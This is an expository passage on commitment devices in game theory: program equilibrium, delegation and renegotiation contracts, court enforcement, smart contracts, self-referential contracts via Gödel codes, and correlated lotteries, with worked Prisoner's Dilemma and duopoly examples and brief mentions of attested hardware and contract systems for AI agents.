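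Cooper and colleagues also credit the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who in 1998 described a game where players choose machines that receive each other's descriptions. Rubinstein extended the result beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma to outcomes that each player can protect with a single punishing action. Tennenholtz's theorem also covers randomized strategies and any number of players.

### A commitment with nobody to motivate

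*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of Kalai, Kalai and colleagues' paper on commitment, describes program equilibrium as "sophisticated conditional delegation". Each player hands the decision to a program, as a principal hands it to an agent, but a program needs no wage or other incentive.

In a delegation game, the delegates still choose their actions after the principals have signed the contracts, so cooperation is an equilibrium only if it is in the delegates' interest at that point. In a program game, the players make no further choices after submitting their programs. When two exact-copy programs meet, Row would get 5 if Row's program defected at the last moment, but the program still cooperates, provided that the machine runs the code as submitted.

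Programs also make punishments easier to specify. In the three-player game, player 1's action doesn't affect player 1's own payoff, so a delegate who earned a share of that payoff would have no reason to punish player 2, or to choose player 2 over player 3. The contract would have to pay the delegate directly for the right punishment. With a program, player 1 can just write the punishment into the code.

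The disadvantage is that nobody is there to use judgment either. A sensible delegate might see that an unfamiliar contract is harmless, but a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against an opponent whose code differs by a single space. Later designs try to avoid this by proving or simulating what the opponent will do.

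## Who or what makes the commitment binding

Both arrangements rely on something outside the base game to make commitments binding. Two exact-copy programs cooperate only if the machine runs the code the players submitted, and a delegate responds to a wage only if the principal will have to pay it.

A commitment is externally enforced if the player who made it can break it, but someone else would then make that player pay or do what was promised. A commitment is self-executing if the promised action follows without any further choice by the player, as when a vending machine releases a drink once the coins are in.

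Externally enforced and self-executing commitments have to be checked at different times. A court checks afterwards whether a player kept a commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call a promise "ex post verifiable" if the other players or an outsider can tell from watching the game whether the player kept it. They consider this close to necessary for any external enforcement. Players have to check a self-executing commitment in advance, because once a program has defected, it is too late to discover that it wasn't the one they were shown.

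### What a court has to do

*Contracts between Legal Persons* (Kornhauser and MacLeod, 2010) divides a court's work in a contract dispute into three tasks: finding the facts, interpreting the contract and imposing a remedy. For an invented pay rule that gives a delegate 2 cents if the principal earns $3, the court has to establish that the principal earned $3, read the rule as promising 2 cents in that case, and make the principal pay. The delegates cooperate because they expect the court to enforce the pay rule, even though it doesn't order anyone to cooperate.

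Each task can go wrong. Economic models usually assume that a court can observe some facts perfectly and at no cost, and others not at all. Kornhauser and MacLeod point out that most real facts lie between these extremes. Under the invented rule, a principal who could pass off earnings of $3 as $5 would owe the delegate nothing.

The usual remedy in common-law countries is expectation damages, a sum meant to leave the wronged party as well off as if the other had performed. A party to a contract can therefore choose between performing and paying. In the United States each side also pays its own legal costs, so even a delegate who wins may not be fully compensated, and a claim for 2 cents would not be worth pursuing.

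Some delegates have little or nothing to enforce. Under at-will employment, the default for most standard jobs in many American states, the employer or the employee can end the relationship at any time, and a dismissed employee has no claim to future wages. A principal could therefore show the other player a cooperative contract, dismiss the delegate and play in person. Courts also stay out of some disputes within a company. Kornhauser and MacLeod give the example of Chevrolet and Pontiac, which, as unincorporated divisions of General Motors, could not sue each other.

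A court is less useful if the principal gives the delegate a new objective instead of a wage, as one might with an AI agent, because there is no payment to enforce. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that the other side would need to see much of how the delegate makes decisions before it could believe that the delegate pursues that objective.

### What a program game takes for granted

A program game has no court, but in practice somebody has to ensure what the model assumes: that the code the other program reads is the code that runs, that nobody replaces it before it acts, and that its output takes effect in the base game.

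Tennenholtz addresses the last assumption explicitly, saying that the computer is a tool for running the programs and does not necessarily carry out the actions they select. In the disk-space example the machine can open or close the disks itself, so choosing an action and carrying it out are nearly the same thing. But if a program's output is "ship the goods", a person may still have to ship them, and that person faces the original choice between 3 and 5. Program equilibrium therefore still depends on enforcement by whoever controls the machine and by whatever connects its output to the world.

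Special hardware can reduce how much the players have to trust the machine's owner. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) list code that "can be modified after inspection" among the difficulties for program equilibrium. They describe trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Through remote attestation, the chip can also produce a cryptographic report of which code it is running. This protection slows computation on Nvidia's Hopper chips by at most 7%, so it is practical even for large language models.

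Researchers have extracted secrets from these chips by measuring the timing of memory operations and by exploiting how processors run instructions ahead of time. A leak of the key that signs the chips' reports would affect a program game, because whoever held the key could sign reports for code that was not running. A leak of ordinary data would not necessarily matter, since the programs are public anyway.

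*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses remote attestation in a system for binding AI agents. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights and obtain a visa for at most €2,000. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which also holds the family's passport and the agency's €300 fee. Before each booking, payment or message, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. When the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family.

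Anyone may host the Airlock, because both parties check which software is running before they sign. They no longer need to trust each other or the agent, but they still need to trust the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what its tools do. A correct proof does not protect the parties if the booking tool reports a reservation that the hotel never made. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore make someone responsible for each remaining assumption.

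### How reliable the enforcement has to be

The Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout allows a comparison between an unreliable court and an unreliable machine. Suppose first that both players promise to cooperate and a court punishes each breach with probability *p*, imposing a penalty *F*. Against a cooperator, keeping the promise earns 3 and breaking it earns 5 − *pF* on average. The promise holds if *pF* is at least 2. A penalty of 4 is enough if the court punishes half of all breaches, and 20 is enough if it punishes one in ten.

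Expectation damages would set *F* at 3, since the victim expected 3 and got 0. The court must then punish at least two-thirds of breaches to deter them. If it also penalizes 10% of innocent players by mistake, it must punish about 77% of breaches, because deterrence depends on the difference between the two rates. A victim with a two-thirds chance of winning 3 expects 2 from a lawsuit, so if suing costs more than 2, the victim won't sue and the damages won't deter a breach.

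Suppose both players submit the exact-copy program, but Row can try to replace it secretly with "always defect". With probability *s* the replacement stays secret, so Column's program reads the old text and cooperates, and Row gets 5. Otherwise Column's program reads the new text and defects, and Row gets 1. Row's average payoff from trying is 5*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + 4*s*. Leaving the program alone gives Row 3, so Row gains nothing on average by trying if *s* is at most one half.

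That standard is surprisingly low, but it depends on what happens when an attempt fails. If the machine rejects the new code and runs the original, Row gets 3 after a failure and 5 after a success. Any chance of success then makes the attempt worthwhile, unless somebody penalizes failed attempts. With a 10% chance of success, a penalty of about 0.22 per failure would be enough to deter Row. With a 50% chance, the penalty would have to be 2.

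The last column shows what changes if a player who defects against a cooperator gets 6 instead of 5:

| Arrangement | Condition for cooperation | With a temptation of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise backed by a penalty | *pF* at least 2 | *pF* at least 3 |
| Exact copies, failed replacement visible in time | *s* at most 50% | *s* at most 40% |
| Exact copies, failed replacement costs nothing | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0 |

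If the temptation to cheat grows, a legislature can raise the penalty, but the worst a program can do to a cheater is defect, so the machine has to become more secure instead. Legal penalties also have a limit, because a court cannot collect more than the cheater owns. Kornhauser and MacLeod note that a corporation's liability is generally limited to its own assets. If those assets are worth less than 2, even a court that catches every breach cannot make the promise binding.

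The probability *s* is also the cheater's own estimate. A machine might resist nine attacks in ten on average, but a player who has already found and tested a working attack knows that *s* is close to 1. Column, the honest player, gets 1 by defecting. Submitting the exact-copy program gets Column 3 if Row's text is real and 0 if it is fake, so Column does better by submitting it if the chance of a fake is below two-thirds.

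### Renegotiation and side contracts

Courts generally let the parties to a contract change it if both agree, so a principal and a delegate can privately undo a public commitment. Suppose both delegates work under the public pay rule and expect each other to cooperate. Row's principal privately offers Row's delegate 10 cents to defect. The delegate gets 10 cents instead of 2, and the principal earns $4.90 after wages instead of $2.98. Neither will complain to a court, and Column finds out too late to respond.

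A principal can also cheat by bribing the other side's delegate. Column's principal can openly hire a profit-maximizer and secretly offer Row's delegate 5 cents to cooperate anyway. Row's delegate would have earned 1 cent by defecting, so it accepts, and Column's principal earns almost 5. The small wages that kept the earlier example simple also make the delegates cheap to bribe. In both cases the cheating principal gains almost 2, so a ban on secret deals needs an expected penalty of about 2, the same penalty needed to enforce a direct promise to cooperate.

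The person taking the bribe also needs assurance that they will be paid. *Game Manipulators* (2023) analyses offers in which one party promises to pay another for choosing a particular action. The briber can deposit the money with a notary or in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain.

*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) explains why renegotiation is a general problem for delegation contracts in games where players move in turn. A contract changes the outcome by making the delegate do something the principal would not want at that point in the game. When that point arrives, the principal and delegate can gain by rewriting the contract. If nothing hinders renegotiation, the other players foresee this and the contract has no effect.

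One such hindrance is that the principal may know less than the delegate. In an example from *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008), a proposer makes a low or a high offer, as in the earlier bargaining game, but the larger share is 2 and the smaller is 1. The responder's delegate keeps the responder's share but must pay the principal 2 after accepting an offer and 0.5 after rejecting one. The principal sees whether the delegate accepted, but not what the offer was.

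After a high offer, the delegate breaks even by accepting. After a low offer, accepting would cost the delegate 1 and rejecting only 0.5, so the delegate rejects. The proposer expects this and makes the high offer. If a low offer did arrive, the principal and delegate could together gain 1 by accepting it, but the delegate would first have to ask for a lower payment. The principal would refuse, suspecting that the offer was actually high and that the delegate wanted to keep more of it.

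This doesn't sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The delegate's threat to reject a low offer works because it deters such offers, so the delegate never has to carry it out. But a promise to cooperate has to be kept every time the game goes as planned, and each time there is a temptation to rewrite the contract.

In some simultaneous games, private information can help a delegation contract work as a commitment. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies delegates who have private information about themselves. Their principals announce contracts publicly but can renegotiate them in secret. The announcements can still work as commitments, depending on how the delegates' actions interact and on how each side's action affects the other principal.

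Renegotiation can even make cooperation easier if the other side can see it. Merzoni shows this in a duopoly where owners choose linear contracts for their managers, with one round of renegotiation before production, and the final contracts are public. With the numbers used earlier for the Cournot duopoly, and ignoring the managers' cost of effort, the owners can reach the joint maximum of 450 each by having their managers count production costs at 150% of their actual level, so that each manager produces 15.

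Without renegotiation, these contracts would not last. An owner who faced such a cautious manager could hire an aggressive one, produce 37.5 and earn about 703, while the rival firm cut its output to 3.75 and earned about 70. Renegotiation lets the rival's manager respond. The cooperative contract pays that manager just enough to stay when both firms produce 15. If the other firm switches to an aggressive contract, the manager's pay would fall far below what the manager could get elsewhere, so the manager demands new terms. An owner who foresees this has no reason to deviate, because both firms then renegotiate and end up with aggressive contracts that earn each of them only 288.

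Any symmetric profit from 288 to 450 can be an equilibrium in this way, so the owners still have to settle on one. Merzoni suggests that they would naturally choose the joint maximum. The result also requires that nobody can secretly renegotiate afterwards. Merzoni thinks this is plausible for the chief executives of large companies, because shareholders usually have to approve their contracts and the executives tend to know each other.

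### Replacing a program after the other side has read it

Secretly replacing a program has the same effect as secretly renegotiating a contract, but it is easier because a player who controls the machine can act alone, whereas a principal needs the delegate's consent. If somebody else runs the machine, the player has to bribe the operator, much as the seller in Schelling's house example could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet.

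Replacing a program openly does little harm. Suppose both players may change their programs publicly until a deadline, after which the programs read the final texts. If Row replaces the exact-copy program with "always defect", Column's program reads the new text and defects without Column having to do anything. In Merzoni's duopoly, by contrast, a manager has to notice the deviation and demand a new contract.

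It matters which player commits first. Suppose Row can lock in a program while Column is still free to choose. Row's program cooperates 40% of the time if Column submits one particular program that always cooperates, and defects against every other program. Column gets 1.2 by submitting that program and at most 1 otherwise, so Column submits it, and Row gets 4.2. Simultaneous submission removes this advantage, so the machine must also prevent either player from locking in a program before the other.

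Real commitments often expire as well. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that users can bind to a set of rules for a fixed period. Users could not revoke the rules during that period, and others could verify the commitment. To avoid a gap between commitments, each user could promise to renew well before the old one ran out. If a user failed to renew, the others would find out while the old rules were still in force. In a game played once, the commitment only has to last from the inspection until the action takes effect.

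### Smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and smart contracts are programs that run on those computers instead of on a machine that one player controls. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) describes how such programs could support cooperation in a game played once. Each player deploys a contract that specifies how they will react to the others' actions, and deposits enough money to cover the largest investment it could require. Nobody can change the contract after that. A coordinating contract collects these commitments, searches for a set of actions consistent with all of them, makes the payments and returns what is left of the deposits.

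For games in which each player's investment benefits everyone but players would rather not invest, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that each player match the average of the others' investments, rounded down. Suppose three players can each invest up to 10. If all three follow this rule, they can all invest 10. If one player refuses to invest, the other two each face an average of 5 and drop to 5. The average they face then falls to 2.5, so they drop to 2, then to 1, and finally to 0, and the player who refused gets nothing from them.

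These promises are also consistent with nobody investing. Gudmundsson and Hougaard handle this by assuming that each player judges a set of commitments by the best outcome consistent with it. A coordinating contract could guarantee the better outcome if its code selected it.

Smart contracts can also check for an exact text, as the exact-copy program does. Their code is public on most blockchains, and *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) points out that one contract can require a player to deploy another contract whose text is specified exactly. This avoids having to work out what an unfamiliar contract would do.

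The blockchain can enforce an investment by itself because the money is already there. But a smart contract only "binds what happens on a blockchain", as Ciliberto and colleagues put it, so it needs outside reports of anything else, such as whether a parcel arrived or a factory produced 15 units. The penalty calculation then applies again. In the running game, a deposit of slightly more than 2 would prevent defection if every defection were reported. If only half were reported, the deposit would have to be more than 4. Holding the money in advance removes the risk that a cheater cannot pay, but it doesn't make the reports more reliable.

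Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, compare two smart contracts for buying and selling goods online that do mostly the same job. With one, a seller can deploy a further contract that forces the buyer to reject an item that has arrived, so the buyer loses a deposit. The other resists such attacks.

Even if the moves that both contracts allow look safe, a further contract could undermine them. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a further contract as a way for a player to delete some of their own later moves, which can make an otherwise empty threat credible. Deploying first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always deploy an empty contract. Landis and Schwartzbach show how to check efficiently whether a two-player game resists further contracts when the players can see all earlier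 moves, but the general problem is intractable under standard assumptions.

People can override the result of a smart contract even on a blockchain. The DAO was an investment fund written as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in its code to take more than four million units of Ethereum's currency, then worth about $60 million. The code had run as written, but not as its programmers intended. Ethereum's developers changed the network's software to undo the loss, and the network split when some participants rejected the change and continued as Ethereum Classic. A smart contract is therefore binding only as long as the people who run the blockchain leave its results alone.

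In practice, code and courts can be used together to enforce a commitment. A contract might hold a deposit on a blockchain and release it when an arbitrator confirms delivery. The legal scholar Avery Katz argues in *Contractual Enforcement Institutions and the Structure of Information* that non-legal enforcement can replace or complement legal enforcement, and that the parties should choose according to information and transaction costs.

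### Agreements that a court will not uphold

A court can also refuse to enforce an agreement because of its purpose. Price-fixing agreements are illegal in the United States and void under European Union law, so a cartel member cannot sue another for selling too much. In the duopoly, an owner can gain about 56 by cheating, and the law provides no penalty that would remove this temptation. Refusing to enforce these agreements protects the buyers, who are not party to them.

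A smart contract does not check whether the agreement is lawful. If each firm deposited 57 and the code received reliable reports of their output, it would take the deposit of any firm that cheated. The authorities could still prosecute the firms, but prosecution would not necessarily stop the code from taking the deposit.

Collusion is simpler when all relevant actions take place on the blockchain. Landis and Schwartzbach examine the auctions in which users bid to have their transactions included in the next block. They show that under certain conditions one user can deploy a contract that gets their own transaction included at almost no cost and pushes most other users into a lottery for the remaining space. All users benefit, at the expense of the miners who collect the fees.

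Managers' pay can support collusion without any agreement between the firms. In Merzoni's cooperative equilibrium, each contract rewards a manager for higher profits, as ordinary contracts do, and Merzoni notes that the authorities could not easily recognise such contracts as anti-competitive. Pay linked to a rival's results can have a similar effect. In the duopoly, two managers whose pay depended equally on both firms' profits would want to produce 30 units between them, the cartel output. A court asked to enforce one of these contracts would be hearing a dispute between an employer and an employee.

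Some evidence suggests that firms use pay in this way. In *Motivating Collusion*, Ha, Ma and Žaldokas (2024) studied the US Justice Department's 2013 decision to close several regional antitrust offices. Firms near the closed offices then tied their executives' pay more closely to the performance of local rivals. They also made chief executives wait longer for their awards to vest, which gives them more reason to care about the long-term benefits of collusion.

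In an article for Competition Policy International (2021), the same researchers argue that the closures lowered the chance of detection and therefore the expected cost of colluding. Colluding raises each duopolist's profit from 400 to 450, so an expected fine of more than 50 would deter it, but having fewer investigators lowers the expected fine. The change in pay is only indirect evidence of collusion, but it fits the theory that owners use pay contracts to support agreements they could not enforce in court.

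## What each kind of commitment can be made to depend on

An enforcer can make a commitment binding, but the players still have to choose what it depends on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row wants to cooperate only if Column does too. Row's commitment could depend on the resulting payoffs, Column's action, the contract Column has signed, or the text of Column's program.

The target contracts described earlier refer to payoffs. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models sign contracts before a game of movement and trade. In one version, the models agree on which tiles each will cover for the other, so the contract depends on actions. In another version, one model promises the other up to 20 of the points it will get for reaching the goal, so the contract depends on an outcome.

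In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) study players who can make binding offers to pay each other for particular actions. The players do not always reach an efficient outcome, even when everyone knows the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write.

### Commitments that depend on actions

When two players' commitments each depend on the other's action, it can be impossible to keep both. The two retailers who each promised to undercut the other by $50 are one example. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) gives another, in which two economists in the same department each have a contract guaranteeing that they will earn more than anyone else there.

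*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) studies rules that assign an action to each possible action of the other player. The Prisoner's Dilemma allows four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player, or do the opposite. Two players can therefore choose 16 pairs of rules. In 12 of these pairs, at least one player has a fixed action, so exactly one outcome is consistent with both rules. If both players match, they could both cooperate or both defect. If both do the opposite, one cooperates and the other defects, but the rules don't determine which. In the last two pairs, one player matches and the other does the opposite, so no outcome is consistent with both rules.

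One repair, proposed by Bastianello and Ismail, is to give everyone the worst payoff in the game unless only one outcome fits the commitments, or one of the outcomes that fit is best for everybody. Two players who each commit to matching the other then count as cooperating, since both prefer 3 to 1. A player who switches to "always defect" gets 1, and one who switches to mismatching gets the worst payoff, 0, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Bastianello and Ismail prove a folk theorem of this kind for all two-player games.

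The result depends largely on the added rule, though. With four or more players, the rule can make every combination of actions an equilibrium, however bad, because a player who deviates alone only causes a disagreement and gets the worst payoff. Somebody has to impose that payoff, and Peters and Szentes object that bringing in an outsider to choose the outcome defeats the purpose of letting the players settle it by contract.

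Nigel Howard proposed another repair, metagames, in 1971. At the lowest level, a player chooses an action. At the next level, the player chooses a response to the other player's actions, then a response to those responses, and so on indefinitely. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model found few applications because of this complexity.

### Devices that respond to devices

Kalai and colleagues avoid the circle by letting commitments respond to each other, as the lawyers in their divorce example do. Their term "device" covers anything that chooses an action for a player, such as a lawyer, an advertisement or a program. Each player *i* picks a device *dᵢ* from a set *Dᵢ*, and a response function *R*(*d₁*, *d₂*) gives the pair of actions the devices produce. Both devices are fixed before either acts, so every pair has exactly one outcome.

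For the retailers, a device is an advertisement with a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. If both post $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at $450. The promises no longer conflict, because each refers to a number already printed in the newspaper. Kalai and colleagues would have the newspaper or a legal body reject any advertisement that leaves the price undetermined.

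A table can set out the divorce example in full, with the payoffs used throughout and the row spouse's payoff first:

| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | No lawyer, cooperates | No lawyer, fights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| No lawyer, cooperates | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| No lawyer, fights | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

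Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant because, in every column, it does at least as well for the row spouse as any other choice, and it does strictly better if the other spouse hires one too. Two tough lawyers are also an equilibrium, but a spouse who is unsure what the other will do has no reason to hire a tough one. With target contracts, by contrast, a delegate with any doubt about the rival did better by defecting.

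The "no lawyer" options make the arrangement voluntary. A spouse who chooses one plays the original game, and the other side's lawyer cannot tell in advance whether that spouse will cooperate or fight.

The table assumes that flexible lawyers can recognise each other. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs and leave open which ones are natural and where they would come from. Programs can recognise each other by reading each other's text, and contracts might be able to do the same.

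### Contracts that refer to other contracts

Contracts, like programs, can depend on each other as well as on what happens in the game, because a contract is a text that a court can read. Most models of delegation do not let one contract refer to another, which Katz calls an "ad hoc restriction".

To see how much the restriction matters, suppose Row's delegate in the Prisoner's Dilemma has this contract: "If the other delegate's contract has the same wording as this one, the delegate earns 1 cent for cooperating and nothing for defecting. Otherwise, the delegate earns 1 cent for defecting and nothing for cooperating."

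If both principals use this contract, each delegate earns more by cooperating, whatever the other delegate does. This removes the equilibrium in which both delegates defect, which the earlier pay rule allowed. Column's principal also can't profit by hiring a delegate on flat pay who cooperates 40% of the time, because the two contracts' wording would then differ and Row's delegate would earn more by defecting. Cooperation no longer requires the delegates to predict anything, and the same is true of two programs that each cooperate only with an exact copy of themselves.

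This rule works only if a court can verify the delegates' actions, whereas Katz's folk theorem extends to hidden actions. Katz also gives an example in which such contracts support strictly more outcomes than independent contracts.

Some real laws and agreements refer to each other. Pennsylvania exempts people from its income tax if they work there but live in a state with a reciprocal agreement. Peters and Szentes use this case to show why reciprocity is hard to write down. If state B exempted A's residents unconditionally, A could tax B's residents without losing anything. B's law therefore has to be conditional in the same way as A's, which makes the definition of a "reciprocal law" circular: it is a law that exempts the residents of any state with a reciprocal law.

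Peters and Szentes want players to write any contract they like in an ordinary formal language, and they show that such a language already contains reciprocal contracts. They reject the alternative of declaring "reciprocal" a permitted word and stipulating that two reciprocal laws lead to mutual exemption, because this builds the desired outcome into the list of permitted contracts.

### How a contract can refer to itself

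Contracts are written in the language of arithmetic, which has numbers, addition, multiplication and logical words. A method devised by the logician Kurt Gödel gives every text in this language a unique number, called its Gödel code. A contract can then be a function that takes the code of the other player's contract and returns an action.

Suppose Row wants a contract that cooperates only with copies of itself. In general, Row can't just write "cooperate if the other contract's code is *n*, otherwise defect", with *n* set to the contract's own code. Since *n* is part of the text, changing *n* also changes the code that *n* has to match.

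Peters and Szentes instead start with a template that has a blank, *x*:

```
Take the text whose code is x and write x in its blank.
IF the other contract's code is the code of the result
THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

The template is a text, so it has a code, say 700. Row writes 700 in the blank and signs the result.

To apply this contract, a reader takes the template, whose code is 700, and writes 700 in its blank. The result is the same contract Row signed. If the signed contract's code is 912, it cooperates only when the other contract's code is also 912. The number 912 doesn't appear in the text, but anyone can calculate it from the instructions.

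If Column signs the same contract, both codes are 912 and both players cooperate. If Column signs any other contract, its code is different, so Row defects and Column gets at most 1. This is the exact-copy program written as a contract, and it uses the same trick as Howard's BASIC program. A judge doesn't need to know about Gödel codes beforehand, because the contract can include the method for calculating them.

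In games with more players or different roles, each contract specifies a target for every player's contract and a punishment for each player who might deviate. Peters and Szentes prove that, when players don't randomize, these contracts can support exactly the combinations of actions that give each player at least their minmax payoff, also calculated without randomizing.

### What contracts and programs can each test

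Peters and Szentes use formulas instead of programs partly because a program may run forever, while a formula of arithmetic is always either true or false. The 2009 paper also describes a contract that cooperates with any contract equivalent to a given one, however it is worded. No program can do this for every possible opponent, because no program can always tell whether two other programs compute the same function. On this account, contracts could depend on more than programs can.

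The claim about equivalence is too strong. For any statement of arithmetic, one can write a contract that does the same as a given contract if the statement is true and the opposite if it is false. The two contracts are equivalent exactly when the statement is true. A formula that recognised every contract equivalent to the given one would therefore define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic can do that.

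A contract can depend on the weaker condition that a proof of the equivalence exists. A program can search for such a proof too, but it has to limit the length of the proofs it checks or risk searching forever. So the contract can still express a little more than the program can test. This has little practical use, because a judge would have to carry out the same search.

Once contracts may refer to each other, they can depend on essentially the same things as programs. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* defines an "absolute commitment" as one that is irrevocable and can depend on the content of other commitments, so both qualify. Enforcement still differs, because Peters and Szentes assume a legal system in which the players work out for themselves what their contracts require, and a court provides redress if they don't comply. Unlike contracts, programs can also run each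 other to see what they do.

Both arrangements can be hard to put into practice. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code. This may be impractical, and the agents may have implemented their commitments in incompatible ways.

The law could also reintroduce the restriction that Katz dropped. Szentes (2015), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, shows that firms competing for customers can use contracts on contracts to reach the monopoly outcome, and proposes banning such contracts even though they don't always lead to collusion. Szentes cites a study of North Carolina supermarkets in which Winn Dixie's promise to match competitors' prices led to coordinated prices and left consumers worse off. Most studies, however, find that promises to beat a competitor's price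 do not soften competition.

### Lotteries that the players control together

When everyone knows the payoffs, the main remaining question is whether the players can coordinate their random choices. In the fight-or-relinquish game, a lone fighter gets 10 and two fighters get 2 each. Programs that randomized separately averaged less than the 5 each that a shared coin toss would give.

Kalai and colleagues let the players produce that coin toss themselves. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1, a fall-back action, and a description of a lottery. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome from the lottery. Otherwise, both players use their fall-back actions.

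Suppose the lottery has Row fight and Column relinquish if the result is below 0.5, and the reverse otherwise. Row submits 0.7 and Column submits 0.6. The sum is 1.3, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.3, so Row fights, Column relinquishes, and Row gets 10. As long as Row picks at random, every result is equally likely whatever Column submits, so Column could not have improved the odds by choosing a different number. If Column describes a different lottery, Row falls back on fighting and Column gets at most 2.

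This method gives contracts no advantage over programs. Tennenholtz's theorem gives lower payoffs here because it considers only players who choose one program with certainty. A programmer could instead pick a random number and write it into the program before submitting it. Peters and Szentes report that the method also works for their contracts, with any number of players, if the probabilities are rational numbers. Older delegation contracts do worse. Kalai and colleagues describe the theorem of Fershtman and colleagues as covering only non-random actions that improve on an equilibrium in non-random actions, so in this game it offers nothing better than 2 each.

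Limiting what a device can read sometimes helps to sustain an agreement. Kalai and colleagues consider a version of the game with two styles of fighting. When both players fight, the "copier" gets 3 if the styles match and 1 if they differ, and the "trend setter" gets the reverse. The trend setter can hold the copier to 2 on average by choosing a style at random. But if the copier's device can read which style the trend setter has chosen as a fall-back, the copier can match it and get 3. An agreement that gave the copier 2.5 would then fail, because the copier would do better by fighting.

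Kalai and colleagues prevent this by not letting devices react to the fall-back. In Tennenholtz's model the problem doesn't arise, because a program outputs probabilities and the machine draws the action afterwards. Cryptography can also hide a choice a player has made. For example, a player can publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, depending on the choice. Nobody else can tell which, but the player can prove it later by revealing the factors.

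Letting contracts depend on other contracts does not make harsher punishments possible. The trend setter's contract could be written to predict which style a deviating copier will use and pick the other, leaving the copier with 1. But the copier's contract could be written to predict the trend setter's style and match it, and the two contracts cannot both succeed. Peters and Szentes prove that the deviator can always write a contract that draws the same punishment whatever action the deviator wants to take, and then choose the best reply to that punishment. Szentes extends the result to principals who hire agents, showing that a punishment can depend on who deviated but not on how.

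### When the players have private information

So far the players have known everything about the game except each other's choices. If they also have private information, anyone who reads a player's contract may learn some of it.

This sometimes helps. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, treasure is buried in one of three places, and two people must meet there to dig it up. Each lives at one of the places and knows only whether the treasure is there. They cannot talk, and without devices they can succeed at most two-thirds of the time.

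Suppose each player can choose a stubborn device, which stays at that player's home, or a flexible one. The flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise. They then always meet where the treasure is, because each player's choice of device reveals whether the treasure is at that player's home.

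In other games, revealing information makes cooperation harder. In an example from Peters and Szentes, the players face one of two equally likely games, and only Row knows which:

| | Game A, Column plays left | Game A, Column plays right | Game B, Column plays left | Game B, Column plays right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| Row plays bottom | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

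The players want to play top and left in game A and bottom and right in game B, which gives them 3 each. A trusted designer can arrange this by asking Row which game it is and then telling both players what to do. Row has no reason to lie, since Row would get 2 instead of 3 by lying. Column has to agree before learning which game it is, and does so because if Column refuses, both players randomize evenly and Column gets 2.5 on average.

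With contracts, Column's action can depend on the game only if Row signs a different contract in each game. Column can exploit this by signing a contract that leaves the choice open, reading Row's contract, and then choosing. In game A, suppose Row punishes Column by playing top with probability *π*. Column gets 3*π* + 4(1 − *π*), or 4 − *π*, from left, and 4*π* − (1 − *π*), or 5*π* − 1, from right. Row minimizes the better of these payoffs by making them equal, at *π* = 5/6. Column still gets 19/6, or about 3.17, more than the 3 from cooperating. The same calculation applies to game B, so the contracts cannot support the outcome that the designer could.

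The punishment fails because Column knows which game they are playing. If Column didn't know, Row could play bottom in game A and top in game B. Either action would then give Column 4 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5.

*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) describes the payoffs that devices can achieve when players commit after learning their private information. These payoffs must be feasible, incentive compatible (nobody gains by acting as if they had different information), and individually rational given what each player knows when committing. The outcome in which each player gets 3 meets these conditions, so suitable devices could support it. The contracts fail to support it because players can read them and still keep some of their own choices open.

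In the published version of their paper, Peters and Szentes (2012) conclude that contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central designer could, except when information is complete. In the 2009 version, they also find that contracts do as well as the designer when each player's private information affects only that player's payoffs and is independent of everyone else's. What a deviator learns about the others then doesn't weaken the punishment.

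Revealing information can also make players more willing to agree. *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (Celik and Peters, 2014) studies contracts that become void if the players disagree, so nobody can commit to a punishment. In its duopoly, the price is 80 minus total output. Firm 1's unit cost is 48 or 56, and firm 2's is 52 or 80. Suppose each firm's two possible costs are equally likely, and firm 1's turns out to be 48.

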